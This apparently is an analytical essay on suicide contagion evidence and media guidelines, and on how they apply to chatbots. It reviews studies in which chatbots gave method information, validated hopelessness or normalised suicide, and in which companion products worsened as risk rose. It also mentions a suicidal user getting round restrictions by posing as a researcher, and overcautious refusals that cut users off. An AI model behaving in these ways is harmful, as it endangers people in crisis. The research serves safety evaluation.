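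The patients who read the recovery story were also in a worse mood immediately afterwards and more inclined to call a crisis line if they became suicidal. Neither change lasted the week. The researchers checked whether particular diagnoses explained the increase in ideation and found no clear pattern, but the groups were too small for a reliable answer. Journalists can't do much with this finding because they can't print a story only for readers with depression. It still shows that an average benefit can hide harm to some of the people who most need protection.

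### Adolescents

*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) tested a video of about five minutes made by Austrian school students. In it, a 17-year-old boy describes his suicidal crisis and how a teacher, friends and professionals helped him. In the control video, the same boy talks about nutrition and fitness. The researchers assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to one of the two videos and questioned them before they watched it, immediately afterward and four weeks later.

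Immediately after the recovery video, suicidal ideation was 0.09 points lower than in the control group on a six-point scale (0.03 to 0.15), a very small difference. After four weeks the difference was the same size, but the interval ran from 0.19 lower to no difference (P = 0.06). The estimate stayed the same and became less certain, which is a more accurate description than Braun and colleagues' conclusion that the effect did not last.

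Overall intentions to seek help followed a similar pattern. They rose by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale immediately, but the difference was no longer significant after four weeks. The only separate measure that still differed was the intention to seek professional help, and only just (0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.49). The abstract implies that the whole improvement lasted. The immediate increase in overall intentions appeared among girls and young women but not among boys and young men, though males made up only a quarter of the sample.

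The video did not change how much participants stigmatised or glorified suicide. More hopeless participants did not benefit more than others, which does not fit well with the idea that recovery stories mainly help vulnerable people. As in the hospital, the story briefly lowered people's mood. Participants who identified more strongly with the boy had lower suicidal ideation afterwards, which fits the usual explanation that people learn ways of coping from someone they see as similar to themselves.

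### Social media posts

Effects were much larger in the newest experiment. In *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025) showed ten posts to 354 Austrian adults. One group saw posts by a fictitious influencer who had survived a suicide attempt, and the control group saw posts about the boy scouts. The influencer's posts offered encouragement and coping advice but did not explicitly tell anyone to seek help. Average suicidal thoughts fell by 0.71 points on a six-point scale in the influencer group and by 0.03 in the control group. Intentions to seek help rose by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale in the influencer group and by 0.03 in the control group.

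That is roughly seven times the video's immediate effect on adolescents, from only a few short posts, but the experiment's design gives reasons to discount it. Participants answered the same questions minutes apart, before and after reading the posts, so many could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. Intentions rose for every source of help, including parents and priests, which looks more like a general tendency to answer positively than something people learned from the posts. The team recruited partly through one member's social network and analysed only people who finished the survey, 354 of the 1,025 who opened its first page. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

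### The song about a crisis line

One study of the Papageno effect did count deaths. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). According to Arendt and colleagues, the lyrics follow someone who is preparing for suicide but calls the Lifeline and gets through the crisis. In the video, that person is a teenager whose schoolmates bully him because he is gay. The song spent several weeks in the top three of the US charts, and Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards.

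Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2021) examined the 34 days when the song drew the most public attention. On those days, the Lifeline received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 5.5% fewer suicides than expected.

The study is an interrupted time series. The researchers compared the actual counts with a model's forecast, as Fink and colleagues did after Robin Williams's death. This method can show that calls rose and suicides fell at the expected time, and that ordinary seasonal changes don't explain these shifts.

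The study of the song can't show who heard it, rule out other influences on the same days, or show that the extra callers included people who would otherwise have died. Some callers may have been fans who were curious about the number, and some listeners may have taken heart from the song without calling anyone. After Williams's death, American suicides by the reported method rose far more than suicides by other methods, which is evidence that the coverage contributed. The rise in calls to the number in the song's title is equally specific, so the song very probably caused it. The fall in suicides has no similar detail linking it to the song, and there has been no second song of this kind to compare it with.

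Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* that the 2024 US National Strategy for Suicide Prevention refers to the Papageno effect and to Logic's song. In their pilot, young adults with recent suicidal thoughts watched filmed interviews of 20 to 35 minutes with people who had recovered. There were only 16 responses, too few to measure any effect. Most were favourable, but in four the viewer felt somewhat less understood than before, and one participant said they would not sit through such a long interview at their lowest moments.

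### Vienna in 1987

Recovery stories are only one part of the guidelines, so evidence for the Papageno effect doesn't show that issuing guidelines saves lives. Guidelines save lives only if they change what journalists publish and that change reduces suicides.

From 1984, suicides in one kind of public setting in Vienna rose sharply, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote media guidelines and opened discussions with the press, which agreed to stop reporting cases of suicide. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994) found that suicides in that setting fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, counted both suicides and attempts and found that the total fell by more than 80% from the first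 half of 1987 to the second.

The timing of the fall makes it likely that the change in reporting contributed. The campaign began when the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers tend to fall without intervention, but that would not readily explain such an abrupt fall, or one that lasted for years.

It is less clear how many lives the guidelines saved, because some people may have died in other circumstances instead. An early analysis by Sonneck suggested that if the media influenced suicides at all, the influence was substantial only for particular methods. A later analysis estimated 81 fewer suicides a year across Austria after the guidelines (interval 13 to 149), with the fall concentrated where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. The Viennese press also agreed to near-silence, a stricter approach than that of today's WHO guidelines, which ask journalists to cover suicide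 carefully.

### Guidelines in 11 countries

Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after the release of guidelines. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting. The reviewers matched each study's measures to WHO's current recommendations and calculated how much more often stories followed each recommendation afterwards. A ratio of 1.33, for example, could mean that the share of stories leaving out the method rose from 30% to 40%.

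| WHO recommendation | Studies | Ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Don't describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Don't reduce a suicide to one cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Tell stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Don't report what a suicide note said | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

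Only the first three showed a clear improvement. The third is the least certain, because a statistical test suggested that small studies with weak results might be missing. Information on where to find help has the highest estimate in the table, but the studies disagreed so much that the true average could be anything from a slight fall to a thirteenfold increase. The estimate for stories of coping is also uncertain, so it isn't clear that guidelines have led journalists to publish more of the one kind of story that might actively protect readers.

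Only three studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, measured suicides. Their pooled rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is consistent with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The three results also differed widely. The original studies adjusted for existing trends, but the pooled figure only compares suicide rates before and after each guideline release. In the Austrian case those periods lasted 17 and 18 years, so many things besides newspaper style could have changed the suicide rate.

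Even if guidelines worked perfectly, their effect would be hard to detect this way. If celebrity suicides led to two bursts of coverage a year, and each burst raised suicides by 10% for four weeks, they would account for about 1.5% of the year's suicides. Perfect reporting would prevent at most that share, and journalists who follow the rules only somewhat more often would prevent less. An effect of that size would matter in a large country but would be too small to detect with an interval as wide as 0.84 to 1.11. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether guidelines work.

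Scotti Requena and colleagues argue that countries should keep the guidelines anyway, because they cost little, are unlikely to cause harm, and improve reporting on the points most closely linked to imitation, especially the description of methods. WHO also lists work with the media on responsible reporting among its four key strategies for preventing suicide in whole populations, according to the Canadian study *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*.

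The data alone don't establish that guidelines are harmless, since the interval includes an 11% rise. The claim is still reasonable, because it is hard to see how leaving out a method could lead to more deaths. The case for guidelines thus depends mainly on the evidence about harmful reporting and on the low burden of following them. The reviewers, several of whom ran studies that they pooled, acknowledge that little is known about deaths.

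The reviewers also suspect that guidelines work better when journalists help to write them and someone keeps promoting them. Australia did both, and its reporting improved in areas where other countries made little progress, such as care with celebrity suicides. Austria had the largest fall in suicides, particularly in regions where the press worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Results were weaker in Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines. The reviewers could not test this explanation because many studies did not record how the guidelines were put into practice.

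## Whether rules for a mass audience apply to a private conversation

A newspaper prints the same story for everyone and rarely learns who read it. A chatbot writes to one person, who has usually just typed what they want. Developers could still take the media guidelines as they stand and build chatbots to follow them. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Certain content about suicide raises risk in a mass audience.
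2. Chatbots can produce that content.
3. The content acts on a lone user by the same mechanisms.
4. Withholding it costs that user little.

Therefore, chatbots should follow the guidelines.

The conclusion is broader than the premises, which concern content to withhold and so support at most the prohibitions. The advice to give a phone number or tell a recovery story needs its own justification. Each premise may also be true of only some content, in which case the argument holds for only some of the rules.

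### Testing the premises

The premise that content can raise risk in a mass audience holds for only part of the guidelines. The evidence is good for celebrity suicides and method information, but the measured effect of reporting in general is close to zero. The World Health Organization also cites a study of youth suicide clusters by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, in which the first death had often received front-page coverage, a headline that mentioned suicide or the method, or an unusually detailed account. This gives some support to the rules on prominence and headlines, though a death that affects many people directly may also attract more coverage.

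Few people dispute that chatbots can produce such content. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* concludes that commercial chatbots answer some queries with dangerous information and fail to direct people in crisis to help. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT responded harmfully to some suicidal people, including teenagers, according to chats revealed in lawsuits.

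A chatbot that provides information about suicide methods may add to the risk, despite the common objection that the same information is a web search away. Suicides by a method rise after the press reports it, even when people could already have looked it up. A chatbot can also gather scattered details and answer follow-up questions. Acute suicide risk is often short-lived, as WHO notes, so even a delay in finding the information may give a crisis time to ease.

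The third premise is the most doubtful. The three proposed mechanisms are identification with the person who died, normalisation, and easier recall of a method. Samaritans' *Suicide prevention communications guide* also lists grief as a possible contributor. Of the three mechanisms, only easier recall applies unchanged to a private conversation. A user who asks a chatbot about a method may have nobody in mind to identify with, and one conversation doesn't normalise suicide in the way repeated media coverage might.

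Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the real-world impact of chatbot conversations on young people's suicide risk is unknown. Nearly all the studies they reviewed used single prompts written by researchers, which can show how a chatbot responds but not how the response affects the reader.

The best argument for applying the rules to private conversations is that newspaper readers are alone with the story too. A national rise in suicides is the sum of what happened to individuals, and method information doesn't need a large audience to do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about methods is also far more likely to be in crisis than someone opening a newspaper, so giving method information is probably riskier each time in a chat than in print. The argument is weaker for rules meant to stop readers from identifying with a celebrity, unless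 the conversation is about one.

Conversation can also do harm in ways that news reports can't. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* describes a study in which researchers interviewed parents and other people close to 35 adolescents who had died by suicide. The interviewees thought that support and recovery stories on social media had helped, but that imitation, dependence and a growing "suicidal identity" might have done harm. They saw a direct connection between social media and a death only where others had bullied the young person online, which included encouraging suicidal behaviour. Their accounts can't establish what contributed to the deaths, but they point to direct encouragement as a possible harm, and a newspaper can't give that to a particular reader.

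A chatbot could leave out every method and location and still do unintended harm by agreeing with a user that nothing will ever improve. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that training on human ratings favours agreeable replies. The media guidelines offer only partial protection against such agreement, because they cover how to describe suicide to readers, not how to reply to one.

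The fourth premise, that withholding information does little harm, is true of newspapers. A reader loses almost nothing by not learning how someone died, but a chatbot user has asked for something and may have nowhere else to ask. Michel (2025), in *ChatGPT and suicide*, points out that many people at risk do not seek professional help but do search online, where they can stay anonymous and avoid stigma and shame. Saltz and Leibowicz say that some people avoid telling anyone about suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and argue that a chatbot may do harm simply by cutting off someone in crisis. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, similarly argue that detecting an adolescent's distress, refusing and referring them to a crisis service may protect the developer but fail to meet the young person's immediate needs.

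However, a chatbot can decline to discuss suicide methods and still ask the user what happened today, so the user loses little when it withholds method information. The user loses much more when a developer makes the chatbot avoid the whole subject of suicide, which the media guidelines never recommended. Schleider and Morris also warn that open-ended, therapy-like conversations with untested systems can reinforce risk and dependency. They want chatbots to help users reach evidence-based support.

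The argument justifies applying the guidelines to method information, and probably to details of location, which serve the same practical purpose, but it does not justify adopting the guidelines in full.

### What changes in a conversation

A chatbot has less control than an editor over whether suicide comes up, because the user starts the conversation. An editor can keep a story from readers by not running it, but if a chatbot avoids the subject, the user still has the same thoughts and one fewer place to talk about them.

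A chatbot can also ask questions and adapt to the answers. The recovery story in the Viennese hospital trial helped some patients and briefly increased suicidal thoughts in others. A chatbot could in principle find out whether someone wants to hear how others coped, and stop if the story makes them feel worse. Nobody has tested whether chatbots can do this well.

People sometimes show signs of risk by saying outright that they want to die, or by writing that they feel like a burden or cut off from others, which Saltz and Leibowicz list as indirect signs. But Zuromski and colleagues found that chatbots do much worse when risk is indirect, ambiguous or disclosed gradually, as it often is with adolescents. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, which a chatbot usually has no information about. Even clinicians can't predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide, and a person's risk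 may rise and fall within a single conversation.

The media guidelines are for an audience whose risk the writer can't assess, and a chatbot often can't assess a user's risk either. This limits how much a developer should rely on the chatbot adapting its responses to each user. It is also a good reason to withhold method information from everyone, including users who seem well.

The advice against displaying suicide stories prominently doesn't apply directly to a chat, which has no front page. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot that brings up suicide unprompted, or keeps returning to it because the system has stored an earlier conversation. But if a user said last week that they were thinking of suicide, the chatbot can reasonably ask how they are now, as a friend would.

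A private conversation may also last for months. Saltz and Leibowicz report that safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and OpenAI has acknowledged this. Memory can help a system follow a user's progress, but it can also deepen dependence or carry a harmful belief from one session to the next. WHO's warning against repetition concerns many reports reaching many people, and it is an open question whether months of daily talk about suicide affect one person in a similar way.

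### One policy, millions of conversations

An important objection to treating these conversations as private is that the same model and policy shape all of them, even though each user sees only their own chat. Decisions about the model and policy are therefore made on a larger scale than any newspaper editor's. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* cites OpenAI figures indicating that about 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health and that tens of millions of people ask it health questions every day.

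Small errors therefore matter. If about 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats, a policy that harmed one in 100,000 of them would harm 13 or 14 people a week. A company would be unlikely to notice such a rare harm in its own testing. The media guidelines address the same kind of problem, a tiny average effect on a very large audience.

But an overcautious policy reaches just as many people. If refusals caused one in 1,000 of those users to stop talking, that would be about 1,350 people a week. The scale is a reason to test policies carefully before releasing them, but not a reason to choose one policy over another.

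Conversational AI is most like a broadcaster just after a celebrity dies by suicide, when many people ask about the death within hours and one model gives them similar answers. Together, those answers amount to news coverage, so newsroom guidelines for reporting on suicide apply to them almost unchanged.

### #chatsafe, between broadcasting and talking

Researchers faced a similar problem when young people began to discuss suicide on social media, where anyone could publish or reply. In its communications guide, Samaritans likewise tells charities that people who see a campaign online may respond at once and disclose their own experiences, so the charity should plan how to support them.

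Orygen, an Australian centre for youth mental health, responded with #chatsafe. The guide is for people aged 12 to 25, according to *Can #chatsafe support parents and carers beyond Australia?*, and posts based on its international versions reached more than a million young people in six weeks.

*The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team wrote the #chatsafe guidelines using the Delphi method, in which panels of experts rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's ratings between rounds. Researchers use this method when there is little direct evidence. The team drew 284 possible pieces of advice from 73 publications and asked 43 professionals and 27 young people to rate them. The guidelines include the items that at least 80% of each panel rated essential or important, about 170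 in total.

*#chatsafe* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) begins with a flow chart. Readers choose whether they want to post something, share their own thoughts or help someone else. Those who want to help then decide whether they think the person is at risk now, a step that media guidelines don't have, and their answer determines which advice they get.

The guide keeps the newsroom rules on methods, locations, images and glorifying language. Like WHO, it rejects the phrase "committed suicide", but it does so because words that make suicide sound criminal or sinful may lead someone to fear judgement if they ask for help. This reason suits conversation better than WHO's. The guide adds advice on looking after oneself and on replying to a person who may be suicidal, including how to ask directly. It also tells readers that it is all right not to respond.

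The panel of young people wanted the guide to recommend always reaching out directly to someone who might be suicidal, but the panel of professionals did not, so the advice was left out. The professionals worried that young people would take on too much responsibility, and that responding to someone at risk is complicated. Of these concerns, only the complexity of responding is a reason for a chatbot to be careful.

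*#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, for which the researchers recruited 29 professionals and 74 young people, though only 43 of the young people completed both rounds. The new edition has 191 items and covers self-harm, livestreams and influencers. This time, the advice to ask someone directly whether they are suicidal did not reach 80% endorsement in either panel. The researchers still explained in the guide that asking is not unsafe, and made clear that the panels had not endorsed the advice. A Delphi study measures agreement, which may change from one panel to the next without any change in the evidence.

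Evidence that #chatsafe works is still limited. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* mentions two evaluations that found the social media campaign safe and effective, but both only compared participants before and after the campaign. The researchers are still preparing the results of a randomised trial for publication. Jo Robinson, Orygen's head of suicide research, says in its *New chatsafe guidelines help young people* that talking about these subjects safely can reduce risk. The trial should give a better idea of whether this guide reduces it.

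Discussing suicide, even under careful supervision, may not suit everyone. Thorn, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People*, surveyed 131 participants in workshops that helped to design the campaign. Most found the workshops safe, but eight said that taking part had made them feel suicidal and six were unsure. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have felt suicidal anyway. The organisers also had a psychologist available throughout the workshops, whereas a chatbot user has no such support.

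#chatsafe stands midway between broadcasting and talking. A post may reach thousands of strangers, so the newsroom rules apply, but a reply goes to a particular person, so the writer also has to listen. A chat with an AI system is closer to the second situation. The advice on responding to someone is therefore the most useful part for a developer, and the warnings about posts going viral matter much less. There is one gap that the guide can't fill. A worried friend can visit, or tell a parent, and a chatbot generally can't do either.

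### The fourteen recommendations in a chat

Five of WHO's fourteen recommendations apply unchanged to a private conversation with a chatbot, seven apply with changes, and two do not apply.

| WHO recommendation | In a chat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say where to find help | Changed form | The chatbot can ask where the user lives and what they have already tried, suggest one suitable service and keep talking. |
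| 2. Teach the facts about suicide | Carries over | False beliefs do harm in any medium. The chatbot can correct the one the user holds without listing others. |
| 3. Tell stories of coping | Changed form | A chatbot has no recovery of its own to describe and should not invent one. It can ask what has helped the user before, or offer a real person's account. |
| 4. Take care with celebrity suicides | Carries over | Many people ask about the same death at once, so the answers together resemble news coverage. |
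| 5. Take care when interviewing bereaved people or those with experience of suicide | Changed form | Nobody is gathering material for a story, but the user may be grieving or in crisis, and questions can still cause distress. |
| 6. Recognise the effect on journalists | No application | The advice protects newsroom staff. Employees who review flagged chats need similar support, but that doesn't affect what a chatbot should write. |
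| 7. Don't give suicide prominence or repeat stories unduly | Changed form | There is no front page. The chatbot should not introduce stories of suicide unprompted, but it may ask again about a risk the user has disclosed. |
| 8. Don't describe the method | Carries over | This rule has the best evidence, and a person who asks is more likely to be at risk than an average reader. |
| 9. Don't name or describe the location | Carries over | A location can be practical knowledge, just as a method can. |
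| 10. Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Changed form | The rule governs the chatbot's own words. Correcting a distressed user's vocabulary would only discourage them from talking. |
| 11. Don't reduce a suicide to one cause | Changed form | It applies fully to other people's deaths. If users blame their own suicidal thoughts on one event, the chatbot should take that event seriously and ask what else is going on. |
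| 12. Don't use sensational headlines | No application | A chat has no headline. Avoiding the word "suicide", as a headline writer should, would make it harder to talk plainly. |
| 13. Don't use images, footage or links from the scene | Carries over | Chatbots that search the web or generate images can supply such material, and it may come back to mind in a later crisis. |
| 14. Don't report what a suicide note said | Changed form | Quoting a real note carries the same risk as in print. A request for help with writing one is a warning sign, so the chatbot should decline and turn to the user's safety. |

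The tenth recommendation is the hardest to follow in a conversation, because sympathy can easily make suicide sound understandable. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how skilled clinicians handle this by acknowledging the patient's pain and gently questioning the conclusion the patient draws from it. For instance, they might look with the patient at the evidence for the patient's belief that they are a burden. A chatbot can likewise say that the pain makes sense without presenting suicide as a reasonable response to it.

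### Five cases

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother died by suicide last month and asks why he did it. The rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause is useful here, because bereaved people often settle on one event, sometimes one they blame themselves for. The chatbot can explain that many things contribute to a suicide and that she may never know them all. If she describes how he died, the chatbot should not add details, but it has no reason to cut her off.

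A woman bereaved by suicide may also ask a chatbot whether the man who died suffered. Samaritans tells journalists never to suggest that a death was quick or painless, but that rule was written to protect strangers and doesn't give her the comfort she is asking for. The chatbot doesn't know whether he suffered. It can say so kindly and suggest that she ask the doctor or coroner who dealt with his death. WHO counts people bereaved by suicide among those most vulnerable to imitation, so the chatbot should also ask how she is coping and tell her about bereavement support.

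A chatbot should give suicide statistics to a student who wants them for an essay, since refusing would protect nobody. The advice to journalists carries over well. WHO recommends explaining what a rate means and treating comparisons between countries with caution, because countries record deaths differently. Samaritans suggests looking at three or more years together, since a single year may depart from the trend. The chatbot can also avoid alarming words such as "epidemic".

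A user who claims to be a student may not be one. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who, while actively suicidal, got around a chatbot's restrictions by presenting his questions as research. Because the chatbot can't check, it should give an answer that would also be safe for someone in crisis. It can give national rates by age and sex, but it shouldn't compare methods. A student who needs official figures on methods can go to the national statistics agency. This makes work harder for some honest researchers, but it is only an inconvenience.

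When a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a character who dies by suicide, the mass-audience rules apply directly to the book because it is meant for many readers, even if they fit the chat poorly. The evidence on fiction is thin, but a novelist can usually leave out the method without weakening the story. The chatbot can help with what the character hides from the family, what a friend notices, or how people live afterwards. It can also suggest a scene in which someone reaches the character in time, if the plot allows one. If the character's situation starts to resemble the novelist's own, the chatbot can pause the fiction and ask the novelist about it.

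When a user asks about a celebrity's death, the chatbot should do what a careful reporter does. WHO advises waiting until the cause of death is known and focusing on the person's life and work, and on the effect of the loss. A chatbot should say when the cause is unconfirmed, and should not guess at reasons or give the method. Unlike a reporter, it can also respond when a user identifies with the person who died, which media guidelines try to prevent. If the user writes that they feel just as that person must have felt, the chatbot can ask about it straight away.

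The media guidelines help least with the last user, who says that they want to die. They cover what to withhold and where to send the user, but almost nothing else in the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a more suitable model, a form of training called QPR (question, persuade, refer). It teaches members of the public to ask about suicidal thoughts, encourage the person to accept help and put them in touch with it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots might take this role instead of acting as emergency services. An advantage of the role is that it doesn't depend on predicting who will attempt suicide.

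If the danger is immediate, the chatbot should urge the user to call emergency services or a crisis line and to get someone to stay with them. Otherwise, there may be time to do more than give a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a phone number is not a safety plan. A safety plan is a document that a person writes with a helper, listing their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact, and how to put distance between themselves and any means of suicide.

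## How chatbots handle method questions and suicidal reasoning

The two newsroom prohibitions with the strongest case for applying to chatbots are those against giving method information and against normalising suicide or presenting it as a solution. Safety plans include putting distance between a person and any means of suicide, and withholding method information is an attempt to limit access to knowledge in the same way. The prohibition on method information is easier to follow because developers can work out in advance what most of it looks like, whereas a chatbot can make suicide seem reasonable without writing a single sentence that looks wrong by itself.

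### Why withholding method information may save lives

The most dangerous part of a suicidal crisis is often short. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* that people often move from suicidal thoughts to an attempt too quickly for anyone to intervene. Many survivors have told researchers that only minutes or hours passed between their decision and the attempt, though their memories of the crisis may be unreliable.

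Methods differ greatly in how often they are fatal, so which ones a person knows about and can reach during a crisis affects whether they survive. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so getting someone through the crisis usually prevents their suicide rather than delaying it.

Withholding method information could reduce deaths even if everyone still made an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would use a method that is fatal half the time, and 50 would die. If a lack of information leads 20 of them to use a method that is fatal a tenth of the time, 42 die. The number falls further if some of the 100 also put off the attempt until the crisis eases.

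The best evidence is about physical access to methods. Several countries have seen fewer suicides after making a highly lethal method harder to access, and the World Health Organization counts this among its key prevention strategies. The evidence about access to information is less direct. Suicides by a reported method have risen after celebrity deaths, and suicides in Vienna fell when newspapers stopped covering the method involved. It is not yet known whether fewer people die when a chatbot declines to answer questions about methods.

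If information about suicide methods is easy to find elsewhere, a chatbot that declines to provide it delays a novelist or researcher only briefly. The objection that declining is pointless because people can find the information elsewhere is strongest for bare facts that many websites publish, and weakest for an answer fitted to one person's circumstances. Users can sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards, so declining will delay some people without stopping them.

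### The 2025 baseline

The best-known test of how chatbots handle such questions dates from August 2025. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk that someone could use the answer to each question to carry out a suicide, on five levels from very low to very high. The researchers then put every question 100 times each to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

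None of the chatbots answered a very-high-risk question directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that when the chatbots declined to answer, they gave a general message suggesting that the user contact a friend, a professional or an emergency hotline. A fixed or near-fixed message of this kind is called a scripted referral.

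Between the extremes of risk, the chatbots were about as likely to directly answer questions that clinicians rated high-risk as those they rated low-risk. ChatGPT answered slightly more of the high-risk questions (78%) than of the low-risk ones (73%), but this difference means little because each level had only five questions, and one question that a chatbot always answers moves the average by 20 points. It is more worrying that ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal particular methods are, since the argument for withholding information applies most strongly to these.

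*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. The same review describes a test in which older chatbots assessed case descriptions of military veterans and rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. Although the task was different, the chatbots again failed to distinguish degrees of risk.

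McBain's test measured directness, which is only loosely related to harm, since a direct answer may be careful and useful and a refusal may be cold. The clinicians rated the risk of each question but didn't specify the ideal reply, so we can't infer from the test how often a chatbot should answer a medium-risk question.

### Newer models on the same questions

In *Beyond Simulations*, first released in January 2026, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues put the same 30 questions to seven newer models, again 100 times each. One of the models was Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Its maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the six researchers. The table gives the percentage of direct answers at each level of risk.

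| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 36 | 63 | 5 |
| Low | 89 | 93 | 92 | 65 | 55 | 69 | 27 |
| Medium | 62 | 69 | 66 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| High | 34 | 79 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Very high | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these models distinguish between the middle levels of risk, so the main criticism from 2025 no longer holds in general. GPT-5 answered fewer questions at each step up in risk. GPT-5.1, a later version, answered 79% of the high-risk questions and answered one very-high-risk question 81 times out of 100. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 but worse than GPT-5. A new version can evidently do worse than an earlier one, which is a reason to repeat the test with every release.

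A second set of ten prompts, on suicide and self-harm, came from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The share of potentially harmful replies was 0.4% for Ash, 8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12 to 13% for GPT-5, DeepSeek and Kimi, 29% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for GPT-5.1. But nearly every reply from every model to plainly unsafe requests was appropriate, so such tests no longer distinguish between models.

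Stamatis and her colleagues accessed all the models through developer interfaces, without the extra safeguards that companies build into their apps, so someone using the ChatGPT app might have seen different replies.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The same researchers also examined 10,000 user conversations with Ash from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier displays a banner with resources when it detects risk in the user's messages.

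A language model flagged 800 of the transcripts for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real cases. In 77 of the 80, the conversational model had offered crisis resources. The remaining three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three out of 800 conversations. But the 800 include hundreds that the classifier had caught and 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. The classifier missed real risk in 80 conversations, leaving the model as the only safeguard, and the model failed in three of them, or about 4%, which is still a good result.

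The psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the automated checks had found. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The researchers calculate from this sample that failures probably affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in about half of those. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate from 54% to 100%.

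The audit recorded whether replies included crisis resources. A reply can contain an accurate hotline number and still agree with the user that life is hopeless, so the results provide little evidence of whether chatbots follow either prohibition. The researchers warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains hotline text.

### Companion chatbots in a simulated crisis

The most direct evidence on both prohibitions comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026). The team, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested six products as the public used them between May and July. They wrote profiles of six fictional people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and had a language model play each one in 20-turn conversations. The person had suicidal thoughts without a plan in half the conversations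 and was planning a suicide in the other half.

On Character.AI, the team tested three characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bully. Including the other five products, they tested eight versions in 960 conversations. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including giving method information, glorifying or normalising suicide, and validating harmful beliefs.

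| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist and the best friend did about as badly as the bully. The two companion products also became more harmful when the danger was greater. Replika averaged 6 harmful instances per conversation when the person had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the person had a plan. The best friend's average rose from about 11 to 21, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

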